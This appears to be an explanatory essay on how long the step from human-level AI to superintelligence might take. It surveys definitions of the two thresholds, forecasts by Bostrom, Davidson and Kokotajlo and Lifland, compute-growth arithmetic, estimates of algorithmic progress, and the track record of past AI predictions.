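# From human-level AI to superintelligence: how long the step could take

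## What counts as human-level AI, and what as superintelligence?

Human-level AI, or artificial general intelligence (AGI), is an AI about as capable as a typical person on most cognitive tasks. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is an AI that far exceeds humans on virtually all cognitive tasks, not only in a few fields such as chess. Researchers use "takeoff" to mean both the transition from AGI to ASI and the time it takes. Their estimates of that time range from minutes to centuries, partly because they disagree about how hard it is to improve an AI and partly because they set the two thresholds at different levels.

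The statistician I. J. Good gave the best-known early argument that machines would not stop at the human level. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) imagined a machine that far surpasses every intellectual activity of even the cleverest person. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better machine than people can, its successor could do the same, and human intelligence would fall far behind in what Good called an "intelligence explosion". Good expected the first such machine to contain vast artificial neural circuitry, but declined to guess what principles later ones would follow. Good thought it more probable than not that the first would be built within the twentieth century, in a passage Vernor Vinge later quoted in *The Coming Technological Singularity*.

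That date was wrong, but the argument never depended on it. The argument gives a reason to expect a series of better machines, but no estimate of how long each takes to build. It also starts well above the human level, since Good's machine already beats everyone at everything, so it leaves out the range between a typical person and the best designer.

In *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined a superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", including social skill, wisdom and scientific creativity. He predicted that it would become technically feasible not long after human-level AI, for four reasons. First, AIs would help build better AIs, which would help build better ones again. Second, computers would keep getting faster. If processor speed doubled every eighteen months, a human-level AI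 would think twice as fast after eighteen months and eight times as fast after four and a half years, with no change to its software. Third, funding would rise, because an improvement to an AI is worth far more once the AI can do a person's work. Fourth, AIs could copy skills from one another. Once one AI had mastered a field, others could load its program or its learned connections and start at the same level, whereas every human student starts from scratch.

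Faster hardware is the weakest of these, at least on its own. It yields what Bostrom called "weak superintelligence", a mind with roughly the abilities of a human brain but much faster. The feedback from AIs building AIs could do more, but the paper doesn't estimate how strong it would be or say how long "not long" is. In a 2008 postscript, Bostrom put the probability of superintelligence by 2033 below 50%, and explained that he had argued for an early date without denying that there were arguments against it.

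### How developers make and improve an AI

In his paper, Bostrom looked mainly to software that imitates how the brain learns. Today's leading systems are large artificial neural networks, and developers use computation both to train them and to run them. In training, computers repeatedly adjust the network's parameters, the numbers inside it, until its outputs improve across an enormous body of examples or practice tasks. For a leading model, this can occupy many thousands of chips for months. Running the model means using the finished parameters to answer a question or do a piece of work, which takes very little computation by comparison. Copying skills between AIs was a conjecture in 1998, but it is now routine, because a company can run many copies of a model at once, each with everything the original learned.

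Effective compute is physical computation multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. In a 2023 report on takeoff for the funder Open Philanthropy, Tom Davidson gave the example that one operation spent on training with 2025 software might be worth ten with 2020 software. A laboratory can double its effective compute by buying twice as many chips or by finding a method that reaches the same result with half the computation. The second kind of improvement is called algorithmic progress.

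Recursive self-improvement is a process in which AI helps develop better AI, which then helps more. The AI's share of the work can range from a small part, such as writing training examples for its successor, to all of it, which would mean running a laboratory with no human staff.

### Slow, moderate and fast takeoff

In the 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom sorted takeoffs by their length. A slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. According to *Superintelligence 6*, a summary of the chapter for an online reading group, he argued that the speed depends on the effort put into improving the AI and on its recalcitrance, his word for how much effort a given gain in intelligence takes. Effort should rise when AI reaches the human level and attracts investors, and rise faster after "crossover", the point past which the AI's own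 work drives most of its further improvement. Bostrom concluded that a fast or moderate takeoff looked likely, but he didn't rule out a slow one.

The organiser of the reading group broke this argument into ten steps and did not think it held. The organiser most doubted the claim that a human-level AI would either grow explosively before crossover or already be close to it. An example in *Superintelligence 6* shows how far away crossover can be. Suppose Google makes its search engine 10% faster, and its employees spend 0.5% of their working hours searching. The company saves 0.05% of its work time, so its next improvement arrives almost no sooner. Improvements to a product compound only once the product does a large part of its maker's work.

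Bostrom had suggested that a human-level AI might quickly become much more capable by reading the internet. A participant in the same discussion objected that an AI would probably have read most of it already on the way to human level. This is what happened with language models, whose training data include large parts of the internet, so this source of sudden gains is mostly used up.

### Where the thresholds lie

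"Human-level" doesn't specify which human, and people differ with their education, culture and tools. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) therefore rejects the phrase as a definition, arguing that without a fixed person to compare against, it expresses a sociological comparison rather than a formal property of a machine.

One practical way to define both levels is by comparison with people. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), defines AGI as AI that matches the median human on most cognitive tasks. ASI should reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on a single problem for ten years, and do so in perhaps a tenth of the time or less. A group that size is comparable to a specialised research field or a large corporation. The experts are limited to the technology of 2010, because otherwise the bar would rise whenever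 people got better tools. In the extreme case, the experts could build a superintelligence and use it to solve the problem.

Bostrom's 1998 definition compares the machine with the best individual brains. He doesn't count companies or the scientific community as superintelligences, because in many fields they perform worse than one brain does. For example, nobody can hold a real-time conversation with the scientific community. Genewein and colleagues instead require the machine to outperform such groups. An AI somewhat better than the leading expert in every field could therefore come close to Bostrom's definition and still fall well short of theirs. They accept that an AI at expert level across a broad range of tasks would arguably be a form of superintelligence, but they place it between their two thresholds.

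They also defend leaving the thresholds rough. The thresholds are based on a theoretical measure of intelligence, an agent's average performance over all computable tasks, with simpler tasks weighted more heavily. Intelligence is continuous on that scale, and AGI and ASI only need to be far apart. Rough thresholds are reasonable for their main question, which is how AGI could technically lead to ASI, but they are less helpful for estimating how many years that would take.

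Forecasters tend to tie their definitions to jobs. The definitions collected in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) include AI that performs most economically valuable work at or above human level, and AI that can carry out most professions at least as well as a typical human. Both may be harder to meet than a definition based on matching the median person, since the typical member of a profession has years of training that the median person lacks.

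Other forecasters measure from a milestone within AI research. The superhuman AI researcher (SAR) is an AI that a company would prefer to a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025), in *Takeoff Forecast*, defined this more exactly as a system that does the job of the best human AI researcher thirty times faster, and cheaply enough for the company to run thirty times as many copies as it has researchers. A SAR need not be good at anything outside AI research. Their artificial superintelligence (ASI) has to be better than the best professional at every cognitive task, by twice the margin that separates the best professional from the median one. They measured the corresponding margin for researchers on a logarithmic scale. On such a scale, if the best person in a field were worth ten median ones, the superintelligence would be worth a hundred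 of the best.

### Uneven abilities

All these definitions are harder to apply because an AI's abilities do not rise together. Musser (2026), in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, distinguishes how general an AI is from how capable it is, giving the examples of a pocket calculator, which is superhuman but narrow, and the first large language models, which were general but barely articulate.

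Recent systems are general but very uneven. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath (advanced mathematics), 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0 (operating a computer) and 41.4% on AutomationBench (automating work), according to AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026). After the release, Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, announced that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said much the same. Neither specified a definition or a test, and no generally accepted test exists. Months earlier, *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, 2026), by four academics in *Nature*, had reached a similar conclusion and argued that the evidence was clear. Ben Goertzel, an early champion of the term AGI, told Musser that Astra worked faster than Goertzel could but lacked a creative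 spark. They all agree on much of what the systems can do, but disagree about which abilities a system needs to count as AGI.

*Organizing Intelligence* (2026) models each person as a point whose coordinates are that person's abilities in different domains. The convex hull of these points, the smallest region without dents or holes that encloses them all, contains every average profile that a firm staffed only by humans could have. An AI inside this region is a "minimal AGI", and an AI that dominates the whole region is superintelligent. An AI that proves theorems better than anyone alive but handles office work worse than most clerks is neither, because its mathematics puts it outside the region and its office work stops it from dominating the region. If its strengths stay ahead of its weaknesses throughout its development, it could become superintelligent without ever having been a minimal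 AGI.

Genewein and colleagues argue that current models already surpass people in many respects and fall short mainly in generality, so the first system to match the median person across most tasks will already be superhuman at many of them. It will therefore be part of the way to superintelligence. How quickly the rest follows depends on which abilities came last. If AI became good at AI research early, it will have been speeding up its own development for some time before anyone declares AGI, whereas much of the speed-up and much of the work will still be to come if research judgment developed late.

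### How the endpoints change the answer

Ajeya Cotra, who writes the blog Planned Obsolescence, estimated in 2026 that changing the definition of powerful AI can easily double or triple the median forecast of someone who expects it within a few years. Cotra distinguishes three stages in the automation of any field. At "adequacy", AIs can make at least some progress without people. At "parity", removing the AIs would slow the field more than removing the people. At "supremacy", removing the people would speed it up. For AI research, Cotra guessed that it would take a couple of years to go from adequacy to parity and less than one more to reach supremacy. On those guesses, two people who agree about what will happen could put the time to supremacy at about three years or at less than one, depending on whether they start timing at adequacy or at parity.

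Surveys show much larger gaps. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) cites a 2023 survey of AI academics in which the median date for AGI was 2047 under one definition and 2116 under another. That is a 69-year difference in just the starting point of the interval between human-level AI and superintelligence.

Kokotajlo and Lifland's sequence begins with a superhuman coder, an AI as good as the best human programmer at the coding in AI research, and much faster and cheaper. Next come the superhuman AI researcher (SAR), then a superintelligent AI researcher, vastly better than the best human at AI research, and finally artificial superintelligence (ASI). For each step, they estimated how long human researchers would need with a fixed supply of hardware and no help from the new AIs, then simulated the same step with that help. The last column here gives the time between their median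 dates.

| Step | Humans only, median | With AI's help |
|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder to SAR | 4 years | 4 months |
| SAR to superintelligent AI researcher | 19 years | 4 months |
| Superintelligent AI researcher to ASI | 95 years | 5 months |

The first figure comes with a caveat, because Kokotajlo and Lifland gave a 15% chance that the first superhuman coder would already be a SAR. The months in the right-hand column come from multipliers for the speed of software progress. They guessed that a SAR would make progress 25 times as fast as humans alone, and a superintelligent AI researcher 250 times, so 19 years of human work would take a few months as the multiplier rises from 25 to 250. Moving the endpoint from the SAR to ASI increases the time in the middle column from four years to more than a century, and in the right-hand column from four months to thirteen.

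The choice of endpoint therefore matters enormously unless AI speeds up research by factors of this size. The two forecasters acknowledged that these factors rest substantially on intuition. Their 80% range for how long the last step would take with human effort alone runs from 2.4 years to a million years. The AI Futures Project has since replaced this forecast with a new model, in which some simulated runs go from SAR to ASI within months and others stall until more computing power arrives.

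Davidson's Open Philanthropy report measures takeoff speed over a different interval, from when AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to when it could readily automate all of them. "Readily" means that organisations would find the change profitable and could make it within a year if they gave it priority. The model's median for this interval is about three years, nearly all of which comes before Bostrom's takeoff begins. Davidson chose this interval because he believed the more important disagreements concern the progress from limited but economically huge AI to human-level AI.

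Davidson's best guess was that the step from AGI to superintelligence would take less than a year. He reasoned that AGI would multiply the effort going into AI software more than tenfold, when the efficiency of that software was already doubling about once a year. But in the Open Philanthropy report, AGI means matching a human professional on practically all cognitive tasks, which is a higher bar than the median person. Superintelligence means surpassing humans very significantly on those tasks, which is probably a lower bar than tens of thousands of experts with ten years to work. Davidson's estimate therefore covers only a middle portion of the interval that Genewein and colleagues describe.

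## Why is it hard to predict when a programmer could build a superintelligence?

Even if everyone agreed on the two thresholds, a forecast would still require knowing how large the gap between them is and how fast developers are closing it, and nobody has a reliable figure for either.

Suppose a superintelligence needs some multiple of the effective compute behind the first human-level AI, and effective compute grows by the same factor every year. The wait in years is then the logarithm of the multiple divided by the logarithm of the yearly growth factor. A 1,000-fold gap takes three years to close at tenfold yearly growth, because 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000. A million-fold gap takes about ten years at fourfold growth.

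| Required rise in effective compute | Wait at tenfold growth a year | Wait at fourfold growth a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000-fold | 3 years | 5 years |
| 1,000,000-fold | 6 years | 10 years |

Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute is growing about tenfold a year, counting better chips, more spending on chips and better algorithms, but they warn that the true rate could be much higher or lower. Their figures for chips and algorithms alone give roughly fourfold growth a year, so fourfold is a reasonable guess for a period in which spending has stopped growing. The two gap sizes are only illustrations, because no one has measured how much additional effective compute a superintelligence would need, or shown that adding compute would be enough.

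### How much computation the task needs

Forecasters have traditionally estimated the computation needed for human-level AI by estimating how much a brain performs. They then extend the trend in computer prices to the year when that much computation becomes affordable. Muehlhauser (2016), in a study of AI timelines for Open Philanthropy, reviewed several such calculations. One implied that hardware equivalent to a brain already cost about $3 an hour, while another put the date between 2042 and 2087.

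Estimates of the brain's computation differ by many orders of magnitude, and how much this affects the predicted date depends on how fast computing grows. If the computation a dollar buys grows 1.5-fold a year, two people whose estimates differ by a factor of a million will predict dates 34 years apart. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, the gap is six years, provided that growth lasts.

Muehlhauser gave these calculations very little weight, because good algorithms can make up for weak hardware and most of the AI scientists he had spoken to expected software to be the bottleneck. Computers had probably had the computing power of a honeybee's brain for some time, yet nobody knew how to build a tiny robot that could fend for itself outdoors and build a home with others. On the lowest estimates of the human brain's computation, a programmer in 2016 already had enough hardware for a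 human-level AI and lacked only the program. The hardware needed for superintelligence is even harder to estimate, because there is no brain to use as a reference.

### Which ideas are missing

*How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) distinguishes progress by "grind", which takes a lot of work and money, from progress by insight, which takes unexpected new ideas. People are fairly good at estimating how long grind will take. Making a video game involves plenty of creative work, for example, but publishers' release dates are seldom wildly wrong. The paper's example of a problem that needs insight is proving the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers from 1859. Mathematicians seldom tried to predict when someone would prove it.

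Genewein and colleagues report that AI systems have since found faster algorithms for multiplying matrices and constructed a proof about a version of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. AI can evidently help to supply such insights, which may shorten the wait for others, but that doesn't make it easier to predict when they will come. With the Riemann hypothesis, mathematicians at least knew exactly what they had to prove, whereas researchers don't know how many insights they lack for superintelligence or what those insights are about.

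John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, made much the same point in 1977. McCarthy said that the field needed 1.7 Einsteins and 0.3 of the Manhattan Project, with the Einsteins first, and that it would take five to 500 years. The remark comes from a collection of early forecasts by Muehlhauser (2016), *What should we learn from past AI forecasts?*

Genewein and colleagues see fairly broad agreement that training a large network on human data, fine-tuning it, and letting it reason at length before it answers will not be enough to reach human-level AI. Researchers can now name some of what is missing, and many groups are working on additions such as continual learning, which would let a model keep learning after its training ends, and more reliable decisions in changing environments. These additions extend the present approach. A new architecture or training method would be a paradigm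 shift, and Genewein and colleagues consider the timing and effects of such shifts nearly impossible to predict.

It might be possible to build a superintelligence without making any individual model smarter. Suppose a company can run millions of copies of a human-level AI, and the copies cooperate well enough to outperform tens of thousands of human experts. The company then has a superintelligence as Genewein and colleagues define it, but they consider it an open question how much a large group of near-identical AIs gains from working together. Forecasters therefore can't say whether the main thing missing is an idea or more chips.

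### No scale above the human level

To predict when a trend will reach a threshold, a forecaster needs a scale that extends that far. Benchmarks, the standard tests of AI, stop measuring progress too early. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review by the research organisation RAND, leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release, meaning the best models score too close to the maximum for the test to distinguish between them.

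The problem gets worse above the human level, where people can no longer supply the reference answers or judge the work quickly enough. Genewein and colleagues say that designing a practical test of general superhuman intelligence, as opposed to superhuman performance on separate tasks, is an unsolved problem. Their own definition is impractical as a test because scoring a model against it would require tens of thousands of experts to work for ten years. They add that people might not recognise a superintelligence if they gave it only mundane tasks.

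One partial remedy is to combine benchmarks. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) puts many tests on a single statistical scale, so that harder tests can still measure progress after easier ones saturate. A forecast made this way in September 2024 would have slightly underestimated the progress that followed. That is a good result, but it covers a short period, and such a scale is well grounded only up to its hardest test.

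Even a new version of the same test can make the gaps between models look larger. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the model has a 50% chance of completing. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) compared seven models that METR had measured on two versions of its test. Where one model's horizon was twice another's on the old version, it was typically about 2.3 times as long on the new one. Counted in doublings of the time horizon, the same models seem to improve about 20% faster on the new version, though with so few models the 95% confidence interval runs from 2% to 39%. Costa calculated that reliably detecting a 10% change would require about 31 models measured on both versions.

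### Evidence held inside companies

Costa set out to build a forecast but instead audited the evidence for one, covering 62 AI systems released up to August 2026. An obvious way to forecast is to plot ability against the computation used in training, which requires both figures for the same systems. Costa found no public estimate of training compute for 19 of the 27 closed systems, whose developers keep the parameters private. Those 19 include every closed system in the sample from 2026. All 35 open-weight systems, whose parameters anyone can download, have an estimate, but none has a METR time horizon. Only seven of the 62 systems have both a compute estimate and a time horizon.

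Costa chose the systems by hand, so the proportions might differ in a complete list. But the data is missing for the newest closed models, where forecasters need it most. The ability measurements also depend heavily on one source, since 52 of the 71 quantitative results in the audit come from METR's time-horizon test. A flaw in METR's tasks or methods would affect nearly three-quarters of these results.

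Algorithmic progress is even harder for outsiders to observe. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes estimates of it as highly uncertain because data are lacking. The report adds that if progress continues at the top of the estimated range, models could reach the same abilities in 2030 with 10 to 100 times less computation. Even in that case, the figure spans a factor of ten, which equals a year's growth in effective compute at the rate Genewein and colleagues estimate.

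The most useful figure may be how much AI already speeds up AI research. The RAND review calls this the leading indicator most relevant to rapid gains in ability. Companies can track it internally, while outsiders have to infer it from indirect signs. According to the review, companies will probably be reluctant to share it because of competition and the fear of regulation. A programmer at a leading company can therefore know much more about the current pace than anyone outside. That knowledge helps in forecasting the next model, but it is little help in predicting ideas that nobody has had yet.

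### Acceleration against rising difficulty

The worked example assumed a constant growth rate, but the rate could rise or fall. AI can speed up research by taking over more of it. However, each further advance may take more effort, because researchers have already used the easier ideas. Genewein and colleagues describe these as two exponential processes "racing against each other". In the long run, the outcome depends on the difference between their growth rates, which can be small even when both rates are large.

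Suppose that AI raises the total research effort by 50% a year. If the effort needed for each advance rises by 45% a year, progress speeds up by about 3% a year and is 40% faster after ten years. If the effort needed rises by 55% a year instead, progress slows by about 3% a year and is 28% slower after ten years. After the first year, the speeds in the two cases differ by only 7%. People outside the AI companies would probably struggle to detect that difference, because published estimates of how fast algorithms improve range from threefold to sixfold a year. Genewein and colleagues add that neither rate has to stay fixed. Difficulty may rise faster at larger scales, and a breakthrough may strengthen the acceleration.

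Forecasting errors grow much faster if the growth rate keeps rising. In the simplest version, called hyperbolic growth, the growth rate is proportional to the level already reached. Starting from a level of 1, the level after *t* years is 1/(1 − *t*/*T*), which becomes infinite when *t* reaches *T*. If a forecaster sets the initial growth rate about 10% too high, they might calculate that *T* is ten years when it is really eleven. After 9.9 years, they would forecast a 100-fold increase when the true increase is tenfold. With ordinary exponential growth, the same error in the rate would lead them to forecast a 100-fold increase when the true increase is 66-fold.

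Under hyperbolic growth, the date depends mainly on the initial growth rate and on whatever eventually stops the acceleration. The size of the gap hardly affects it. On the ten-year curve, a 1,000-fold increase and a million-fold increase arrive less than four days apart, whereas in the table the larger gap doubled the wait. The acceleration has to stop at some point, since no real quantity becomes infinite. Genewein and colleagues note that frictions usually slow such growth long before it approaches infinity and bend the curve into an S, but nobody knows where this would happen for AI research, whose automation has only just begun. They conclude that a median forecast may not be very informative, and recommend using several different models and revising them often.

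### The record of past predictions

People have been predicting human-level AI since the 1950s, so there is some evidence of how well they do it. Armstrong and Sotala used a database of 257 AI predictions that two researchers had collected for the Singularity Institute. Of these, 95 gave a date for human-level AI, which Armstrong reduced to a single year. The predicted dates were often fifty years apart. About a third of the predictions put human-level AI 16 to 25 years away, and the 15 that had already failed showed a similar pattern.

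The study found no support for another popular suspicion, that people predict AI will arrive just before their own deaths. Of the 55 predictions Armstrong and Sotala could test, only 12 fell within five years of the predictor's expected death.

Research on expertise suggests that experts judge best when they repeat similar tasks and quickly learn whether they were right. Someone predicting the first human-level AI has only a single event to predict and gets almost no feedback before it happens, so there is reason to expect poor predictions.

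The study's most striking finding, that experts' predictions looked just like those of non-experts, turned out to be a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, traced it to a misread spreadsheet column, and both of the study's authors agreed. The column recorded whether a prediction rested on unexplained expert judgment, not whether an expert had made it. The comparison counted I. J. Good and the futurist Ray Kurzweil each as both an expert and a non-expert.

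Armstrong then regrouped the predictions by the predictor's field, and AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* reports the results. People working specifically on AGI placed it 10 to 25 years ahead in 54% of their predictions, futurists in 47%, other AI researchers in 27% and everyone else in 13%. After the correction, most groups' predictions still cluster in that range, though to different degrees.

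Some of that difference probably comes from who chooses to speak. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* is a cleaned version of the data with 65 predictions. Among those made since 2000, the median date is 2033 for AGI researchers and 2051 for other AI researchers. People who think AGI is close have more reason to work on it. Surveys also gave dates roughly a decade later than public statements by similar people, perhaps because people with surprising views are more eager to publish them. The predictors also often knew one another. Muehlhauser found that about 70% of the collected forecasts came from three groups: the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit circle of futurists from the 1990s, and people whom one interviewer questioned in 2011 and 2012.

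This makes the record weaker evidence than 95 independent failures would be. The record also includes longer forecasts. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, 27% expected adult human-level AI within 20 years and 42% expected it to take more than 50. Muehlhauser offers a plausible explanation for why answers usually range from 10 to 50 years. People who have no idea when a technology will arrive may choose that range because anything sooner seems unreasonable without a clear path and anything later seems overconfident.

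More recent errors have often gone in the other direction. In a 2022 tournament, superforecasters (people chosen for their accuracy on earlier questions) gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts in the field gave it 8.6%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament*. AI systems reached that level in July 2025. According to the RAND review, the median date for AI that outperforms humans at every task moved 13 years closer between two large surveys of AI researchers held a year apart, so at least one of those medians is wrong by more than six years, whatever the true date.

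All of these forecasts concern particular skills or human-level AI. Nobody has yet been able to check a forecast of the time from human-level AI to superintelligence.

### Do steady trends in computing settle the date?

If people predict AI badly, relying on trends seems sensible. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) examined five well-known cases and concluded that models do better than expert judgment. In the 2022 tournament, individual forecasters failed to beat a simple algorithm that extended the current trend, partly because many questions concerned things that change slowly. Computing has some of the steadiest trends. For example, the computation used in the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year for a decade. The RAND review accepts that such trends help with prediction.

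Forecasts of computing power predict only an input to AI. Genewein and colleagues consider it fairly tractable to predict how much computation will be available, but hard to predict what abilities it will produce. Armstrong and Sotala had earlier made a similar criticism of forecasts that expect AI in the year when computers match the brain's computing power. Such forecasts hold only if no new insight is needed, and the people making them often didn't address whether that was true.

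Scaling laws, which are formulas for how a model's performance improves with computation and data, can only partly predict its abilities. They have predicted the performance of larger models in the same family very well, but have failed in other settings. Even a correct prediction of a test score can be a poor guide to whether a model can do useful work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that a model that scores 90% on a programming benchmark may still be unable to build a working application.

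Extrapolation is therefore most useful over short distances. A company that plans to train its next model with ten times as much computation is going only a little beyond what it has already measured. Predicting when superintelligence will arrive requires extending the curve beyond the range of every existing test, and through a period when AI's own contribution to research could change its slope. If growth holds, the trend gives the year when effective compute will have risen 1,000-fold, but not whether that increase is enough for superintelligence.

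## How do better algorithms bring the date closer?

Researchers measure what better algorithms add to effective compute by fixing a level of performance, such as a test score, and tracking how much computation developers need to train a model that reaches it. If this year's best method reaches the same score with a third of the computation last year's needed, algorithms have become three times as efficient.

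A developer can use a better algorithm to reach the same ability with less computation, or to reach a higher ability with the same computation. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho illustrates this with a curve of ability that rises with training computation and shifts left with each algorithmic improvement. Published rates of improvement mostly measure how much computation is saved in reaching old abilities, but the date of superintelligence depends on reaching new ones.

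### How fast algorithms improve

Early figures came from image recognition. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, rebuilt published image classifiers and measured how much training each needed to match AlexNet, the best system of 2012. By 2019 the requirement had fallen 44-fold, halving about every 16 months, a rate that *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings* (2026) still uses for comparison. In 2022, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu fitted a statistical model to image classifiers and got a halving time of nine months. Their 95% confidence interval was wide, from four to 25 months, according to Tadepalli (2026) in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*.

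Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, applied a similar method to 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. They compared how well the models predicted the next word in standard collections of text. Prediction errors shrink as a model gets more parameters and more training text. They assumed that a year of better methods has the same effect as multiplying each of these quantities by a fixed factor, and fitted the two factors to the data. Training computation is roughly proportional to parameters times text, so the product of the two factors gives the equivalent increase in computation. They estimated that the computation needed for a given error halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval from 4.5 to 14.3 months.

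Extrapolating that rate from 2014 to 2023 gives a 22,000-fold gain in efficiency, but the data contain no direct example of even a 10,000-fold gain. Over the same period, the physical computation used for leading models grew about a million-fold.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, by Anson Ho and four colleagues, gives a higher estimate. It combines results from 38 benchmarks and 179 models into a single scale of ability. Within each of three families of Llama models, methods stay the same, so differences in ability should come from computation. Ten times as much computation added about 0.39 points on average. Among leading models, ability rose by about 0.30 points a year more than extra computation could explain. A developer using the old methods would have needed about six times as much computation to gain those 0.30 points, so algorithms improved about sixfold a year. This estimate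 depends heavily on which Llama family is used. It is fourfold with the Llama 2 models alone and 20-fold with the Llama 3.1 models alone.

| Estimate | What it measures | Gain in efficiency per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | Image recognition, 2012–2019 | 1.7-fold | not given |
| Erdil and Besiroglu | Image recognition | 2.5-fold | 1.4 to 8 |
| Ho and colleagues | Predicting text, 2012–2023 | 2.7-fold | 1.8 to 6.4 |
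| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 38 combined benchmarks | 6-fold | 1 to 50 |

Even these ranges may be too narrow. The language-model estimate wrongly assumes that all developers have equally good methods at any given time. In the Epoch AI essay, Ho calls Parker Whitfill's criticism of this assumption "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal". Whitfill calculated that true growth could be as much as nine times slower. On the other hand, the estimates largely leave out post-training, the later stage in which developers teach a model to follow instructions and reason at length. Including post-training, Ho guesses that efficiency improves about tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between twofold and 50-fold. *The Closing Window* (2026) similarly reports published estimates from threefold to 60-fold.

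### What the rate does to the wait

Genewein and colleagues reached their figure of tenfold yearly growth in effective compute by multiplying yearly growth factors of 1.5 for the computation a dollar buys, 2.5 for spending on chips and a cautious 3 for algorithms, then rounding down from 11.25. Without algorithms, the product is 3.75. That is close to the yearly growth of the largest training runs over the past decade, though the *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts that growth nearer fivefold.

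The same arithmetic shows how much algorithms shorten the wait for a 1,000-fold rise in effective compute.

| Yearly gain from algorithms | Wait if spending grows 2.5-fold a year | Wait on a constant budget |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.2 years | 17 years |
| 3-fold | 2.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 6-fold | 2.2 years | 3.1 years |
| 10-fold | 1.9 years | 2.6 years |

Better algorithms make the most difference when budgets stop growing. Threefold progress then saves more than twelve years, compared with a little over two while spending is still rising. Going from threefold to tenfold saves only another year or two, so which estimate is right matters less than whether progress would continue at roughly these rates. The table is based on the assumption that it would, whatever happens to spending, but this would be wrong if new algorithms help only in ever larger training runs.

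### A laboratory, a small company and one person

How soon a programmer could do a piece of AI work depends on their budget. Genewein and colleagues give the example of a fixed piece of work that costs $1 billion in computation today. They assume that the cost falls to a quarter each year, because chips improve 1.5-fold a year and algorithms threefold. The same work would then cost about $244,000 after six years, $15,000 after eight and $954 after ten.

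Suppose a laboratory spends $1 billion on the first superintelligence, and the cost of repeating the work falls at this rate. A company with $250,000 could repeat it six years after the laboratory, and a person with $1,000 could do so after ten. If costs fell tenfold a year, the delay would shrink to less than four years for the company and to six for the person. Faster algorithmic progress helps the lone programmer both by bringing the laboratory's date forward and by shortening the delay that follows.

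The example is about the cost of running AI, which has been falling at least this fast. Tadepalli cites an estimate that better algorithms reduce the computation needed to reach a given score on graduate-level science questions by a factor of about 3.2 a year. Genewein and colleagues report that the price customers pay for a given score has fallen by a factor of 5 to 13 a year, partly because of competition. They also warn that more advanced AIs might need far more computation, and that companies might spend the savings on research instead. Training costs fall at broadly similar rates, but a programmer who wants to train a model also needs the methods, some of which companies keep secret.

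In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) analysed 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025 to find out how much those methods are worth. They estimated that DeepSeek got 2.3 times as much out of its computation as small developers did, and Microsoft about 60 times as much. If the computation needed for a given result fell fourfold each year, an outsider would need three more years to make up for a 60-fold disadvantage. However, two models from the same company could differ 40-fold in efficiency, so a good part of the variation reflects how each model was specialised and tuned, and an outsider might do well on a narrow task.

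*The Closing Window* raises the possibility that one consumer graphics chip could eventually be enough to train a dangerously capable model. This depends on how well algorithmic improvements work on small computers.

### Gains that appear only at large scale

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to account for the 22,000-fold gain piece by piece. They trained small versions of the transformer, the 2017 network design behind today's language models, and swapped out one modern component at a time, such as the way a model encodes word order or the procedure that adjusts its parameters. They then measured how much more computation the model needed to reach the same error.

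Most of the tested changes each saved less than half the computation. Together, including the switch to the transformer from an older design called the LSTM, they made training only 7.9 times as efficient. Multiplying their separate gains gives 21.7, so the improvements partly overlap. Adding published estimates for changes not included in the tests, such as better data, brought the total gain to about 76-fold, which left a factor of about 290 unexplained.

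They next compared the designs at sizes from 1.6 million to 29 million parameters. A transformer without the post-2017 improvements trailed a modern one by about the same factor at every size, but the LSTM fell further behind as size increased. It needed 7.9 times as much computation as the transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a better one. On the fitted curves, every tenfold increase in computation nearly doubles the transformer's advantage over the LSTM.

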